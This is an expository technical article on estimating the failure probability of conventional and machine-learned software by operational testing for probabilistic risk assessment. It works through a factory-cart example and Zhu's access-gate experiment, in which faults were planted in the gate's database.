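# Estimating the failure probability of machine-learned components by statistical testing, for use in probabilistic risk assessment

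## What a risk assessment needs to know about software

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), called probabilistic safety assessment in some countries, is a method for finding the ways a technical system can cause harm and computing the probability of each. Analysts describe accident scenarios, which are chains of events leading from an initial disturbance to a bad outcome, and calculate the probability of each chain from the failure probabilities of the parts involved. Zhu (2005), in *Integrating Software Behavior into Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, reduces the method to three questions: what can go wrong, what would follow, and how likely it is. The first full-scale use of PRA was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), and NASA adopted it more widely after the Challenger accident of 1986.

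A probabilistic risk assessment requires a failure probability for every part that can fail. Analysts can estimate this from long service records for pumps and valves, but new software has no such record. One established way to estimate its failure probability is statistical testing, also called operational testing. Testers draw inputs with the frequencies they would have in use, run the software on them, count the failures and infer a probability.

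### One scenario, worked through

In an invented example, a driverless cart carries parts across a factory yard. A camera feeds an obstacle detector, a program that must report any person in the cart's path so that the brakes come on.

The analyst starts from an initiating event, the disturbance that sets off a scenario. In this example, a person steps into the cart's path, and we assume this happens 50 times a year. An event tree then branches wherever things may go well or badly, and each path through it leads to a safe or harmful end state. Suppose the detector misses the person with probability 0.001, the brakes fail with probability 0.0002, and, if the cart does not stop, the person fails to jump clear with probability 0.1. The tree then has five paths, and multiplying 50 by all the probabilities along a path gives that path's yearly frequency.

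| Detector | Brakes | Person | End state | Times per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reports | stop the cart | – | safe | 49.94 |
| reports | fail | gets clear | safe | 0.009 |
| reports | fail | does not get clear | injury | 0.001 |
| misses | never come on | gets clear | safe | 0.045 |
| misses | never come on | does not get clear | injury | 0.005 |

For each person who steps out, the probability of injury is 0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.0002 × 0.1, or about 0.00012. With fifty such events a year, the expected number of injuries is 0.006 a year, or roughly one every 170 years.

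The figure for the brakes comes from a fault tree, a logical diagram that breaks one failure down into combinations of basic events. Basic events are the lowest-level failures, and the analyst assigns probabilities to them directly. Suppose the brakes fail if a control valve jams (probability 0.0001) or if two hydraulic circuits are both out (0.01 each). If the circuits fail independently, the probability that both are out is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Because the probabilities are small, the probability that the brakes fail is approximately the sum, 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002. However, five sixths of the injuries come from detector failures, which have a probability of 0.001, and that figure can't be obtained from maintenance logs.

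*Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives a small example with the same structure as the cart's. The initiating event is a small leak of reactor coolant. The first branch is whether the protection system's software shuts down the reactor, and the later branches concern emergency cooling. Each cutset, a set of events that together suffice for core damage, has the form SC · SF · OF, where SC is whatever has happened before the software has to act, SF is the software failure, and OF is whatever else must fail afterwards. The probability of SF is conditional on SC. Likewise, the cart's 0.001 holds for people who step in front of it in this yard, and is a poor guide to camera pictures in general. Analysts can record such conditions in an input tree, which sets out the ways inputs reach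 the software.

### Why classical PRA left software out

Zhu wrote in 2005 that PRA practice "overwhelmingly neglects" software, although software had by then contributed to the Therac-25 radiation overdoses, the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter and the Ariane 5 accident. Part of the reason is that PRA was developed in nuclear plants, which ran on analog instruments for decades.

The mathematics of reliability was developed for hardware. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that engineers know the statistics of component lifetimes and how to build a reliable system from mediocre parts by duplicating them, but that these methods do not account for design faults. Software does not wear out and has only design faults. Duplicating it does little to improve reliability because redundant channels that run the same program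 fail together, as Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues (2006) observe in *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience*.

Regulators can also approve software without estimating its failure probability. The NRC licenses digital systems on deterministic engineering criteria, and in 2013 its contractors found that there was still no consensus method for modelling such systems in a nuclear PRA.

### How a deterministic program can have a failure probability

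A program that always gives the same output for the same input can still have a failure probability, because the conditions that make it fail may or may not occur. As Chu and colleagues describe it, an error during development leaves a fault in the code, which stays dormant until a particular set of conditions triggers it. In a power plant, those conditions come from the state of the plant.

We therefore do not know exactly which inputs the software will receive, or which inputs trigger a fault. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) remark in *Software Reliability and Dependability* that ignorance of the triggers is unavoidable, since anyone who knew them would fix the fault. Engineers call software failures "systematic", but Littlewood and Strigini hold that the word fits only the mechanism by which a fault produces a failure. The failures a user meets over time are still unpredictable. In 2008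 Brookhaven National Laboratory convened an international panel on this point for the NRC. The panel similarly concluded that software failure is basically deterministic, but that because our knowledge of it is incomplete, failure rates and probabilities for software are meaningful and can be included in reliability models.

The definition follows from this. A demand is one occasion on which a component has to act. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the probability that the component fails on a demand drawn at random from its use. In symbols,

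$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{x} P(x)\,F(x)$$

where $P(x)$ is the probability that a demand brings input $x$, and $F(x)$ is 1 if the program fails on $x$ and 0 if it does not. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the formula in this form. The distribution $P$ is the operational profile, and the procedure that decides whether an output was a failure is the oracle. For a program that draws random numbers as it runs, as most language models do, $F(x)$ becomes a probability between 0 and 1.

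Suppose the illustrative cart meets only three kinds of demand: people in daylight (probability 0.9), people after dark without heavy rain (0.099) and people after dark in heavy rain (0.001). If the detector misses everyone in the third group and nobody else, its pfd is 0.001. In a yard that closes at dusk, the same program would have a pfd of 0, so a pfd depends on how the program is used as well as on the program itself.

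### The objection that software has no failure probability

Many practising engineers reject the idea that software has a failure probability. Daniels and Tudor (2022), for example, argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that software does not corrode, fatigue or vary in manufacture, and that the honest answer to a mechanical engineer who insists on a reliability figure is 1 or 0. They mainly object to the assumption that every execution has the same chance of success, as coin tosses do.

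They give counterexamples. One program keeps a count in a 16-bit variable, which wraps round to zero after 65,535 and spoils the output. It runs correctly 65,535 times, which makes the testers confident, and then fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

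Careless testing can miss these cases, but whether they undermine the pfd depends on what counts as an input. The counter's value and the date both belong in $x$. If the profile covers the whole four-year cycle, leap day has a probability of 1 in 1,461, and ten thousand test days drawn at random from that cycle would almost certainly include it. A single continuous run that stopped the day before would miss it. The NRC study likewise calls for each test case to be a trajectory, a series of successive input values, because a protection system may retain information from earlier inputs.

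But someone has to think of the calendar before the tests can account for it. Daniels and Tudor are right that it is very difficult to identify everything in its environment that a program depends on, and the test results will not show that a condition was omitted. Their argument is best read as being about how well anyone can know $P$, and read that way, it applies more strongly to a camera in a yard than to a counter.

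Standards give mixed guidance on software failure probabilities. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, warns that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate for it, and declines to endorse methods that predict reliability from development metrics such as code structure. The passage does not settle whether testing on operational inputs can predict reliability. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends probabilistic testing and has an informative annex on how much of it to do. Yet Ladkin (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, notes that the same standard deliberately attaches no probability to systematic failure and instead gives components a non-numerical "systematic capability".

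### Failures per demand and failures per hour

A probability of failure on demand (pfd) suits a component that acts only when called on. A component that works continuously needs a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per hour, mile or other unit of use.

One system may need both a probability of failure on demand (pfd) and a failure rate. A reactor protection system can fail to shut the reactor down when it should, which a PRA includes as a pfd. It can also shut the reactor down unnecessarily, which the NRC study treats as an initiating event with a frequency per year. The illustrative cart can fail in the same two ways. Failing to detect a person contributes to its pfd, and detecting an obstacle that isn't there, which makes the cart brake hard in front of the one behind it, contributes to a failure rate per hour of driving.

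Reliability targets for different systems are not interchangeable. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) report that some nuclear protection systems must achieve a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴, while the rules for airliner flight controls are usually read as allowing at most 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Their 1993 paper cites a calculation that even this rate leaves a chance of about 0.1 of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

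The unit matters too, because a failure rate per hour assumes that the hours are alike. They suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible for flight-control software, since it is most likely to cause trouble at take-off and landing. Daniels and Tudor similarly complain that a million copies run for an hour each count statistically the same as one copy run for a million hours, even though the million short runs give no confidence that the program will last two hours.

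### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate

Most testing is done to find faults. The tester picks inputs that seem likely to expose them, such as limits, odd combinations, and anything that went wrong last time. Zhao compares this to a driving lesson, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the pupil does badly. Operational testing is closer to the driving examination. A pupil who stalls on half the hill starts in a lesson will not stall on half of all journeys. Similarly, the failure count from fault-finding tests does not estimate the pfd unless the tester knows how to reweight each case to its frequency in use.

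Edward Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products shows that the number of faults in software can be a poor guide to how often it fails. About a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Such data are scarce because most fault records don't include how much the software was used. IBM had usage data because it charged its customers by machine usage (Jones 2020, *What do we know about software reliability?*).

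A team could fix a hundred bugs and barely reduce how often its users see a failure. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred faults that each cause a failure about once every 5,000 years lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes one about every five years lowers it by 0.2.

Debugging slows down because testing tends to reveal the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, and once these are fixed, the remaining faults cause failures less often. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini follow the testing of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total execution time grew almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, from about 289 to 1,054.

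Adams studied handwritten programs, and the errors of a trained network may not spread over the same range of rates. The distinction between fault-finding and operational testing still applies to trained networks. Zhao considers challenge-oriented benchmarks for language models, which are scored collections of hard tasks, closer to fault-finding, because their makers chose the tasks for difficulty instead of sampling them from actual use.

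### What changes when the component has learned its behaviour

A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Image classifiers and language models are examples. Programmers write a general formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes the numbers until the formula's outputs fit the training examples. The cart's detector in our example is a learned component, trained on yard pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians.

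A machine-learned component usually has no specification in the safety engineer's sense. Engineers can judge a reactor trip signal against a stated function, but they can judge a classifier only against reference labels, which people supply and sometimes get wrong. For a language model, some requirements, such as the right tone for an email, depend on who is asking. This makes $F(x)$ in the formula hard to define. For example, if a detector reports a person half hidden behind a pallet one second late, nobody will have written down before training whether that counts as a failure.

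The inputs to a learned component are also far more numerous and harder to group. A protection program may read a few dozen sensor values, while a colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels has 921,600. This is a difference of degree, since Chu and colleagues already consider testing every path through a large conventional program prohibitive. But a tester can see how conventional code groups its inputs. If the code contains a single pressure threshold, one test well below it stands for many. A learned component has no such visible groups, and Zhao notes that even rewording a task without changing it can alter what a language model does.

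An engineer can read a conventional program and follow its logic to the faulty line. The parameters of a trained network can all be inspected too, but no single one represents a concept such as "person". ONR, the British nuclear regulator, has published a study of AI systems that includes a diagram on this lack of traceability of design intent and another on edge cases that testing may miss. The lack of traceability doesn't affect the pfd formula, which makes no use of the code's logic. But it weakens other grounds for trust, such as code review and evidence of careful development, so the assessment has to rely more on testing.

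Anybody can estimate a detector's probability of failure on demand (pfd) if the detector no longer changes and they have a sample of demands from its real use and a trustworthy verdict on each answer. The difficulty is in getting the sample and the verdicts. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States have published a joint paper on AI, which they class as neither requirement nor guidance (CNSC, ONR and NRC 2024). According to the news site MeriTalk, they state that nobody has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail when it is part of a larger system. Taken literally, this is too strong.

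## Representing software by input trees and output trees

Operational testing needs demands in the proportions in which they arise, and in a risk assessment they arise within particular accident scenarios. *Integrating software into PRA* (Li, Li and Smidts, 2005) presents a test-based method that derives the tests from a scenario and relates their results back to it. The paper introduces the input tree and the output tree and applies the method to the software of an automated gate. Zhu, whose dissertation Smidts co-supervised, lists the procedure in seven steps and studies the same gate.

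### The access gate in a fire

The gate's control system, the Personnel Access Control System (PACS), limits entry to a room or building. A user inserts a card that carries a name and a social security number. If the program finds a match in its database, it asks for a four-digit PIN, and if the PIN is correct, it unlocks a turnstile. If it can't read the card, it asks the user to try again. After three tries it sends the user to a guard, who sees the same messages on a console and can override the program.

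The scenario begins with a fire, which leaves the occupant sixty seconds to get out. The guard may notice the fire and open the gate. Otherwise the occupant has to use the card and the PIN, under stress that grows as time runs out, and the guard may have left his post by then. The two end states are escape and loss of the occupant.

Zhu draws this as an event sequence diagram, a flow chart that serves the same purpose as an event tree. It has fifteen sequences. Fire protection or an emergency exit can save the occupant without the gate. The software appears at four other points: where the guard's command has to open the gate, where the program reads the card, and twice where it handles the PIN. Between these points the diagram compares the elapsed time with the critical time. If the gate opens after 61 seconds, the occupant is lost, even if the program has accepted the right card and PIN.

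### The seven steps

1. **Find the events that software controls or supports.** The analyst searches the accident scenarios, the fault trees and the master logic diagram, a hierarchy that breaks a harmful outcome down into the initiating events that could lead to it. In the fire, the unlocking of the turnstile is such an event.
2. **Specify the functions involved.** PACS has to read the card, check it against the database, read the PIN and verify it. Some requirements concern time: the PACS specification allows less than one second for validating the data.
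3. **Place the functions in the event sequence diagram and the fault trees.** Reading the card becomes a block with two exits, "card read" and "card not read". A program fault, a broken card reader or a mistake by the user can each lead to the second exit. A fault tree under the block separates these causes.
4. **Build the input tree.** The analyst lists the conditions under which inputs reach the function in this scenario. The PIN check may receive the right PIN, a wrong PIN typed under stress, or wrong digits from a faulty keyboard although the user typed the right ones.
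5. **Quantify the input tree.** Each branch gets a probability, conditional on everything that has already happened in the scenario.
6. **Develop and run software safety tests.** Testers run the function on inputs from the branches and record what it does.
7. **Build and quantify the output tree.** The analyst lists the outputs the function may give, right and wrong, works out their probabilities from the test results, and connects each output to what follows in the scenario.

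The arithmetic that joins the two trees is short. Write $s$ for the scenario, $i$ for a branch of the input tree and $o$ for an output. Then

$$P(o \mid s) = \sum_i P(i \mid s)\,P(o \mid i)$$

The input tree gives $P(i \mid s)$, the tests give estimates of $P(o \mid i)$, and the output tree contains the resulting output probabilities. This is the pfd formula with inputs grouped and failures separated by type. Failures are separated because the same wrong output may be harmless in one scenario and fatal in another.

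The formula assumes that test results for a branch apply in every scenario where the branch occurs. That is reasonable for "right card, right PIN", because the program receives much the same data in a fire as on any other day. It is less reasonable for a branch such as "person in the dark", which covers many different pictures. If the scenario changes the mix of pictures within the branch, $P(o \mid i)$ can change.

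### Why each function and each scenario gets its own trees

Zhu specifies that analysts define both trees separately for each function and scenario, because software failure probabilities depend on the inputs, which depend on the scenario. Hardware often doesn't need this detail. A valve, for example, has roughly the same chance of sticking regardless of why the operator turns it.

The effect can be large, as in the cart example. The cart's detector still fails only after dark in heavy rain. Suppose the analyst adds a second scenario that can begin only on the night shift.

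| Condition when a person steps out | Share of demands, any hour | Share of demands, night shift | Probability of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark, no heavy rain | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Dark, heavy rain | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| **Probability of a miss in the scenario** | **0.001** | **0.01** | |

The program is the same in both columns, but it fails ten times as often on the night shift. An analyst who used the first column's figure for the night shift would understate the detector's contribution by a factor of ten.

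The output tree also changes with context. If PACS admits someone whose card should not work, that is a security failure on an ordinary morning, but in a fire the same output lets a person escape. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Failure Modes Taxonomy for Reliability Assessment of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2015) defines the "context" of a safety function by the condition of the plant, the initiating event and the conditions that activate a dormant fault.

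Each function needs its own trees because one function's output affects another's input. The input to the PIN check depends on what the card check lets through. If a damaged database makes the card check accept a stranger, the PIN check receives a demand its designers expected never to occur.

### Kinds of failure at the edges of a function

To build an output tree, the analyst needs a list of the ways in which a function can go wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2006), in *Integrating software into PRA*, a companion article with the same main title, supplied a taxonomy of software-related failure modes and a validation of it. Wei's *A Study of Software Input Failure Propagation Mechanisms* (2006), a dissertation that builds on this framework, gives its four classes of risk contributor:

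- **Functional failures** arise in the function itself, for example when the PIN check rejects a correct PIN.
- **Input failures** are inputs that differ from the expected ones, for example when the keyboard transmits a 3 for a 5.
- **Output failures** affect what the function hands on, for example when the command to open the gate goes out late.
- **Support failures** come from the computing hardware and the physical environment in which the program runs.

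Wei reports that input and output failures made up 57.4% of the failures experienced during the software development of major aerospace systems, and that such failures led to accidents including the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The percentage comes from development, when engineers are still fitting parts together and mismatches are likely to be common. These failures could make up a quite different share of failures in flight, and of the risk, which depends on how often the triggering conditions occur. Still, the figure is a good reason to put bad inputs into the input tree, since testing each function with only well-formed data would never provoke an input failure.

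Wei divides input failures into value failures (a wrong value, a value out of range, the wrong type or the wrong amount of data) and time failures (the wrong moment, rate or duration). Zhu's list, which covers software failures in general, adds load (the quantity that an input or output medium can carry at once), making eight types.

Zhu keeps only value and time for the gate. Zhu drops rate, duration and load for a sound reason: people enter things seconds apart, while the program needs less than a thousandth of a second. Zhu also leaves out amount, range and type because the assumed profile contains no such inputs, but this depends on the assumption that the tester knows exactly what users will enter.

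Zhu also shows what to do if that assumption fails. Suppose 1% of PIN entries turn out to be outside the allowed range and nobody has tested such entries. The most pessimistic course is to assume that the program always fails on them:

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.99\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.01$$

A function with a measured failure probability of 0.001 would then get 0.011, because one untested branch with a share of 1% adds 0.01, ten times the measured value. Zhu calls the assumption extremely conservative and suggests further tests if the branch proves important to the result.

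Some input failures do not cause output failures. A program that only checks whether a pressure is above a threshold gives the right answer for many wrong readings. Wei calls the regions where this happens masking areas and flat parts, and estimates the probability that a wrong input leads to a wrong output. Analysts who treat every input failure as an output failure will overstate the risk.

### Later lists of failure modes

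The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency developed its taxonomy because nuclear risk assessments were modelling digital protection systems in different ways. One earlier case study had found that different modelling methods gave very different results because their assumptions, levels of detail and failure databases differed. The taxonomy covers reactor protection systems and describes them at five levels, from the complete system through divisions, units and modules to basic components such as a microprocessor. It describes how a failure spreads, particularly in units and modules, by the location of the fault, the failure mode, the situation that uncovers it and its effect. Hardware and software have separate failure modes only at the two lowest levels, while above them the taxonomy considers only whether a unit performs its function.

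The scheme gives analysts places to enter reliability estimates but does not refer to any particular method for producing them, so users may have to make that connection themselves. It is also more detailed than an input tree requires, because it was meant to support the collection of failure data from operating plants too.

Thieme, Mosleh and colleagues, in *Incorporating software failure in risk analysis*, object that the earlier lists mix up causes, modes and effects. A memory failure or a deadlock is a cause, while a crash is an effect seen by the user of the whole system. A failure mode, as they use the term, is the manner in which a function fails, such as giving no value, giving a value that is too high, or giving its output too late. They screened eight published schemes on this basis and kept 22 of the Nuclear Energy Agency's 37 modes, 19 of the 31 in Li's scheme and all 12 of Wei's.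 Their final list has 29 modes in four groups, covering the function's own processing, its interaction with other functions, timing and value.

The distinction is useful for an output tree because, if one branch stands for a cause and another for an effect, a single failure can appear in both, and their probabilities can't be meaningfully added. Thieme and colleagues are less convincing when they dismiss software reliability methods as insensitive to context and based on the number of bugs removed. That criticism is fair for models that extrapolate from debugging records, but it doesn't apply to tests drawn from an input tree, because those tests start from the context.

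Some items on these lists do not carry over well to a learned component. The first element in the Nuclear Energy Agency's chain, the location of the fault, has no clear counterpart in a neural network, because all of the network's parameters contribute to every output. Many of the modes that Thieme and colleagues list, such as wrong file formats or incorrect priority between concurrent functions, belong to the ordinary code around the network. They do mention a classification algorithm that fails to detect an object, but as a case of functional insufficiency, in which nothing in the program has broken. The automotive industry covers such cases under "safety of the intended function".

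The value and time modes transfer most easily because they describe only outputs. When a person is in the illustrative cart's path, the output tree could have four branches: the detector reports the person in time, too late, in the wrong place, or not at all. Each branch leads to a different event at the brakes. The analyst can draw this tree without knowing how the network works internally, but someone still has to decide what delay counts as too late.

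### Four limits of the method

Zhu names four limits of the test-based method. All of them apply to conventional software, and some are more restrictive for machine-learned components.

The method needs finished code, so it can't help with risk analysis earlier in the software's life. Thieme and colleagues point out that Wei's extension has the same restriction. They can analyse conventional software earlier, from descriptions of what each function should do. This is mostly not possible for a learned component, because its behaviour doesn't exist before training. After training, the need for finished code is no more limiting than it is for conventional software.

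Modelling also stops at the level of the software component, which may be too coarse. Zhu simulated the fire with the PACS software modelled in different degrees of detail, 500 runs each. The probability of losing the occupant was 0.109 with the software as a single block and 0.053 with the PIN entry simulated digit by digit. The gap seems too large to be chance, although the usual error estimates are only a rough guide because Zhu's simulator steers its runs towards informative cases. An analyst who doubts the coarse figure for PACS can test the card check and the PIN check separately. A trained detector usually can't be subdivided in this way, though engineers can model the tracking and braking code around it in more detail.

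The quality of the assessment depends on how well the analyst identifies the scenarios and draws both trees. Even for the gate, Zhu's simulator produced a sequence that had no path in the event sequence diagram. The diagram allows the guard to intervene only at the beginning and gives the occupant one attempt. In the simulated sequence, the guard presses the button after 4 seconds, but the reset unit is broken. The occupant inserts the right card at 19 seconds and types a wrong PIN at 38. The guard tries again without success, the occupant inserts a wrong card at 52 seconds, and the time runs out.

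The diagram conservatively treats the first mistake as final, so leaving out the second attempt probably doesn't make the total risk look smaller. But that attempt is another demand on the program, and a demand that isn't in the diagram gets no input tree and no tests. Zhu's remedy is dynamic PRA, in which a computer simulates the whole system and generates the scenarios. The number of possible sequences then grows very quickly, and much of the dissertation deals with this problem.

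The branches of the input tree are also hard to choose for a learned component. For PACS they are nearly obvious, because the card and the PIN are each either right or wrong. For a camera picture, the condition that matters might be rain, a low sun, a reflective jacket or something no one would think to name. Random sampling partly compensates for this. If testers draw demands at random from the scenario as it really occurs, unnamed conditions appear in their natural proportions, and the overall estimate needs no branches for them. In the cart's yard, a thousand such demands would have about a 63% chance of including at least one person in heavy rain after dark. The estimate can't be relied on to account for unnamed conditions if testers stage their inputs by hand, or if an analyst reuses the results for the night shift without knowing that darkness and rain mattered.

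Zhu's last limit is the cost of the operational profile, which the analyst needs for every function in every scenario. A detailed profile of a complex system takes time and money, so the analyst has to balance detail against expense. This limit is probably most severe for learned components. Zhu could describe human behavior at the gate with three probabilities: that the user inserts the right card, that the user types the right PIN, and that the guard agrees to open. Test inputs then came from a list of ten employees. A profile for the cart's detector would need pictures of people stepping in front of carts, with light, weather, clothing and distance in the proportions found in the yard. The rarest of those pictures may determine the result.

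## Worked example: testing the software of an access gate

Zhu applies the whole procedure to the gate's software, starting with the habits of the gate's users and ending with the probability that the occupant doesn't get out. Li and colleagues used the same gate in 2005, but every test result and loss figure below comes from Zhu's experiment. Zhu planted the faults deliberately, so readers can calculate the correct failure probabilities by hand and see how close the test estimates are.

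### The users and the planted faults

Zhu removed all hardware failures and allowed the guard to act only when the user asks, so that only the software and the choices of two people affect the outcome. A user inserts the right card with probability 0.55 and types the right PIN with probability 0.55. The guard agrees to open the gate half the time. These assumed probabilities are unrealistic, since users of a real building would not bring the wrong card 45% of the time, but they give most branches of the input tree plenty of tests.

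The building has ten employees. Jacob, Michael, Joshua, Matthew and Andrew may pass the gate, and the cards of the other five count as wrong cards. Each PIN is one digit repeated four times, from Jacob's 0000 and Michael's 1111 up to 9999. A user who types a wrong PIN is equally likely to type any of the other nine.

Zhu then introduced errors into the database. Michael has two records, and the earlier one holds the PIN 5555, so the program refuses his real PIN and accepts 5555 instead. Christopher and Joseph are not authorised to enter, but they also have records, so the program admits them when they type their own PINs. The program can therefore refuse an authorised user who does everything right, admit an unauthorised user, or admit an authorised user who types a wrong PIN.

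### What the tests found

The tester in this experiment knows nothing about the faults and draws inputs from the profile. Each test is a whole session at the gate, in which the user may try up to three cards and then up to three PINs. Zhu computed the failure probabilities after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 sessions.

| Input | Failure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right card, right PIN | gate stays shut | 0 | 0.108 | 0.120 | 0.121 |
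| Right card, wrong PIN | gate opens | 0 | 0.111 | 0.153 | 0.149 |
| Wrong card, right PIN | gate opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong card, wrong PIN | gate opens | no tests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the top row after ten sessions is unsurprising. Only six of the ten sessions had the right card and the right PIN, and if the program fails in 12% of such sessions, six in a row will succeed about 46% of the time. The row of ones is less alarming than it looks because it covers only people who got past the card check with a wrong card. Only Christopher and Joseph can do that, and the database has their correct PINs. The card check stops the other three unauthorised employees before they can type anything.

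Zhu also tested the card check and the PIN check separately. The card check accepted 40.6% of wrong cards in 10,000 tests, and the exact rate is 40%. People with wrong cards were therefore reaching the PIN check, but its original test profile left them out, so Zhu had to add a second set of PIN tests for them.

The PIN check failed in 19.3% of 5,383 entries by users with the right card and PIN. The exact probability is 0.2, because Michael is one of five authorised users and the check always fails for him. The smaller samples were further off. In the hundred-test round, 18 of 53 entries failed, or 34%.

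The session table gives 0.121 for what looks like the same failure, and both figures are right. Zhu classifies a session by the card and the last PIN entered. The four unaffected users sometimes mistype, but they have three tries, and about 91% of their sessions end on the right PIN. Michael usually uses all three tries, and his last entry is the right PIN in about half of his sessions. His share of the sessions that end on a right PIN is therefore 0.2 × 0.496 / (0.2 × 0.496 + 0.8 × 0.909), or 0.12. Using 0.121 in a model that needs the probability per PIN entry would understate that probability by two fifths.

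### Failures that never appeared

The gate never opened in a session with a wrong card and a wrong PIN, so the observed frequency of this failure is 0. Using 0 in a risk assessment would treat the failure as impossible. Zhu instead uses a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior (a probability distribution that expresses belief before the tests) and updates it with the results.

The prior is the beta distribution Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common choice when the analyst wants to assume little. (How much the choice matters is a question for the section on the number of tests.) Updating a beta distribution takes only addition: each failure adds 1 to the first parameter and each success adds 1 to the second. After $N$ tests without a failure, the distribution is Beta(0.5, $N$ + 0.5). The mean of a beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both, so the estimate is

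$$\hat{p} = \frac{0.5}{N+1}$$

This estimate equals half a failure in $N+1$ tests, where $N$ counts only the tests of the branch in question. Of the 10,000 sessions, 209 ended with a wrong card and a wrong PIN, so the estimate for that branch is 0.5/210, or about 0.002. None of the first ten sessions had this combination, so the estimate after them was 0.5, the mean of the prior.

The separate tests of the PIN check gave a more accurate estimate for this branch. Zhu ran 10,000 of them on people with wrong cards, 4,376 of whom typed a wrong PIN, and the estimate fell to about 0.0001. The true probability is 0, because no record in the damaged database matches such an entry.

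Zhu treats lateness in the same way. The 10,000 validations took four seconds in total, an average of 0.4 milliseconds each, and the specification allows one second for each. None was late, so the estimated probability of a late validation is 0.5/10,001, or 0.00005. The formula gives estimates only for the kinds of failure that the analyst has listed.

### From failure probabilities to the loss of the occupant

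Zhu put these probabilities into the fire simulation and counted how often the occupant failed to get out within sixty seconds. One version of the model treats the software as a single block, and another has separate card and PIN checks. Zhu ran each version once with only the observed failures and once with the estimates for unseen failures added. The table gives the share of 500 simulated fires in which the occupant did not get out in time.

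| Tests behind the model | Single block, observed failures | Single block, unseen added | Separate checks, observed failures | Separate checks, unseen added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.342 | 0.245 | 0.177 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.123 | 0.119 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| 1,000 | 0.071 | 0.106 | 0.142 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.105 | 0.093 | 0.107 | 0.105 |

For comparison, Zhu connected the real program to the simulation, with its input and output routines rewritten to fit. These routines make up 185 of the program's 553 lines. With the real code, the occupant was lost in 11.7% of the simulated fires. This figure is not comparable with the losses Zhu found when varying the level of detail, because that simulation included hardware failures.

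Zhu concludes that enough testing ensures a good estimate of risk and that the more detailed model gives better results. The first row supports this, but the others are inconclusive. With 500 runs, a loss probability near 0.117 has a standard error of √(0.117 × 0.883 / 500), or about 0.014, and the difference between two such probabilities has a standard error of about 0.02. These values are approximate because the simulator steers its runs. The single-block results from 10,000 tests, 0.105 and 0.093, are therefore within sampling error of 0.117. The printed figures also show 100 tests of the whole program giving a better result than 10,000, which is not credible. Distinguishing 0.105 from 0.117 with reasonable confidence would take roughly 5,500 runs of each model.

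The ten-test results for the single block are hard to explain. The program turned away one person in those ten sessions, and the guard would have rescued some of the people it turned away, yet the model predicted the loss of a third of the occupants. Zhu attributes the improvement from 0.342 to 0.245 to the proper representation of unseen failures. However, the printed inputs suggest that the loss should have risen, so the fall is weak evidence for the method. The inputs include a new 7% chance of refusing an authorised user, and they give an admission probability of 0.5 for wrong cards with the right PIN, although all three such sessions had ended with an open gate.

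Adding unseen failures, which Zhu calls the conservative strategy, can lower the computed loss for a fire, because a gate that wrongly admits somebody then saves them. For a pessimistic estimate of that loss, an analyst should give positive probabilities to unseen refusals and delays and leave unseen wrongful admissions at zero.

### What goes wrong when inputs share a branch

Zhu also compared the event sequences from the simulations. The real code produced 74 different sequences in 500 runs. The model with separate checks, built on 10,000 tests, reproduced 50 of them and added six that can't happen.

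In one of the impossible sequences, a user inserts a wrong card, then the right one, types the right PIN, is turned away, types the right PIN again and walks out. This can't happen because Michael is the only user the program turns away when the card and PIN are right, and it turns him away every time. The model doesn't distinguish him from other users. It has one branch for "right card, right PIN", which fails with a probability of about 0.2, independently at each entry. It therefore treats a fault that always affects one user in five as a random failure that can affect anyone, and a second attempt usually succeeds.

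If all five authorised users type the right PIN three times running, the program turns away one in five. The model treats the entries as independent and gets 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, which is 25 times too low. The gap is smaller under Zhu's profile, where people also mistype. An authorised cardholder then fails all three entries with probability 0.244, compared with 0.166 for independent draws.

The tests of whole sessions don't have this problem. Of the 7,372 sessions in which the user got through with a right card, 1,801 ended with the gate shut, which is 0.244 again. Each session followed one person through all the retries, so the count already includes the dependence between retries. The single-block model is cruder in other respects, but it keeps this dependence, which the detailed model loses.

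More testing does not fix the problem caused by grouping inputs. There were eight impossible sequences with ten tests and six with ten thousand, because more tests improve the estimate of the 0.2 probability but the model still assumes independent draws. Zhu suggests using the real code in the simulation or giving the model every individual input, either of which is feasible for ten employees and ten PINs.

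In this experiment the error has little visible effect on the loss figures. One reason may be that the guard opens the gate on half of the requests. Another may be that time is short. In one run Christopher types 3333 at 17 seconds, 1111 at 30 and his own code, 5555, at 44, and gets out at 48, which leaves little time for another attempt. A system that allowed dozens of retries would be far more sensitive to the assumption.

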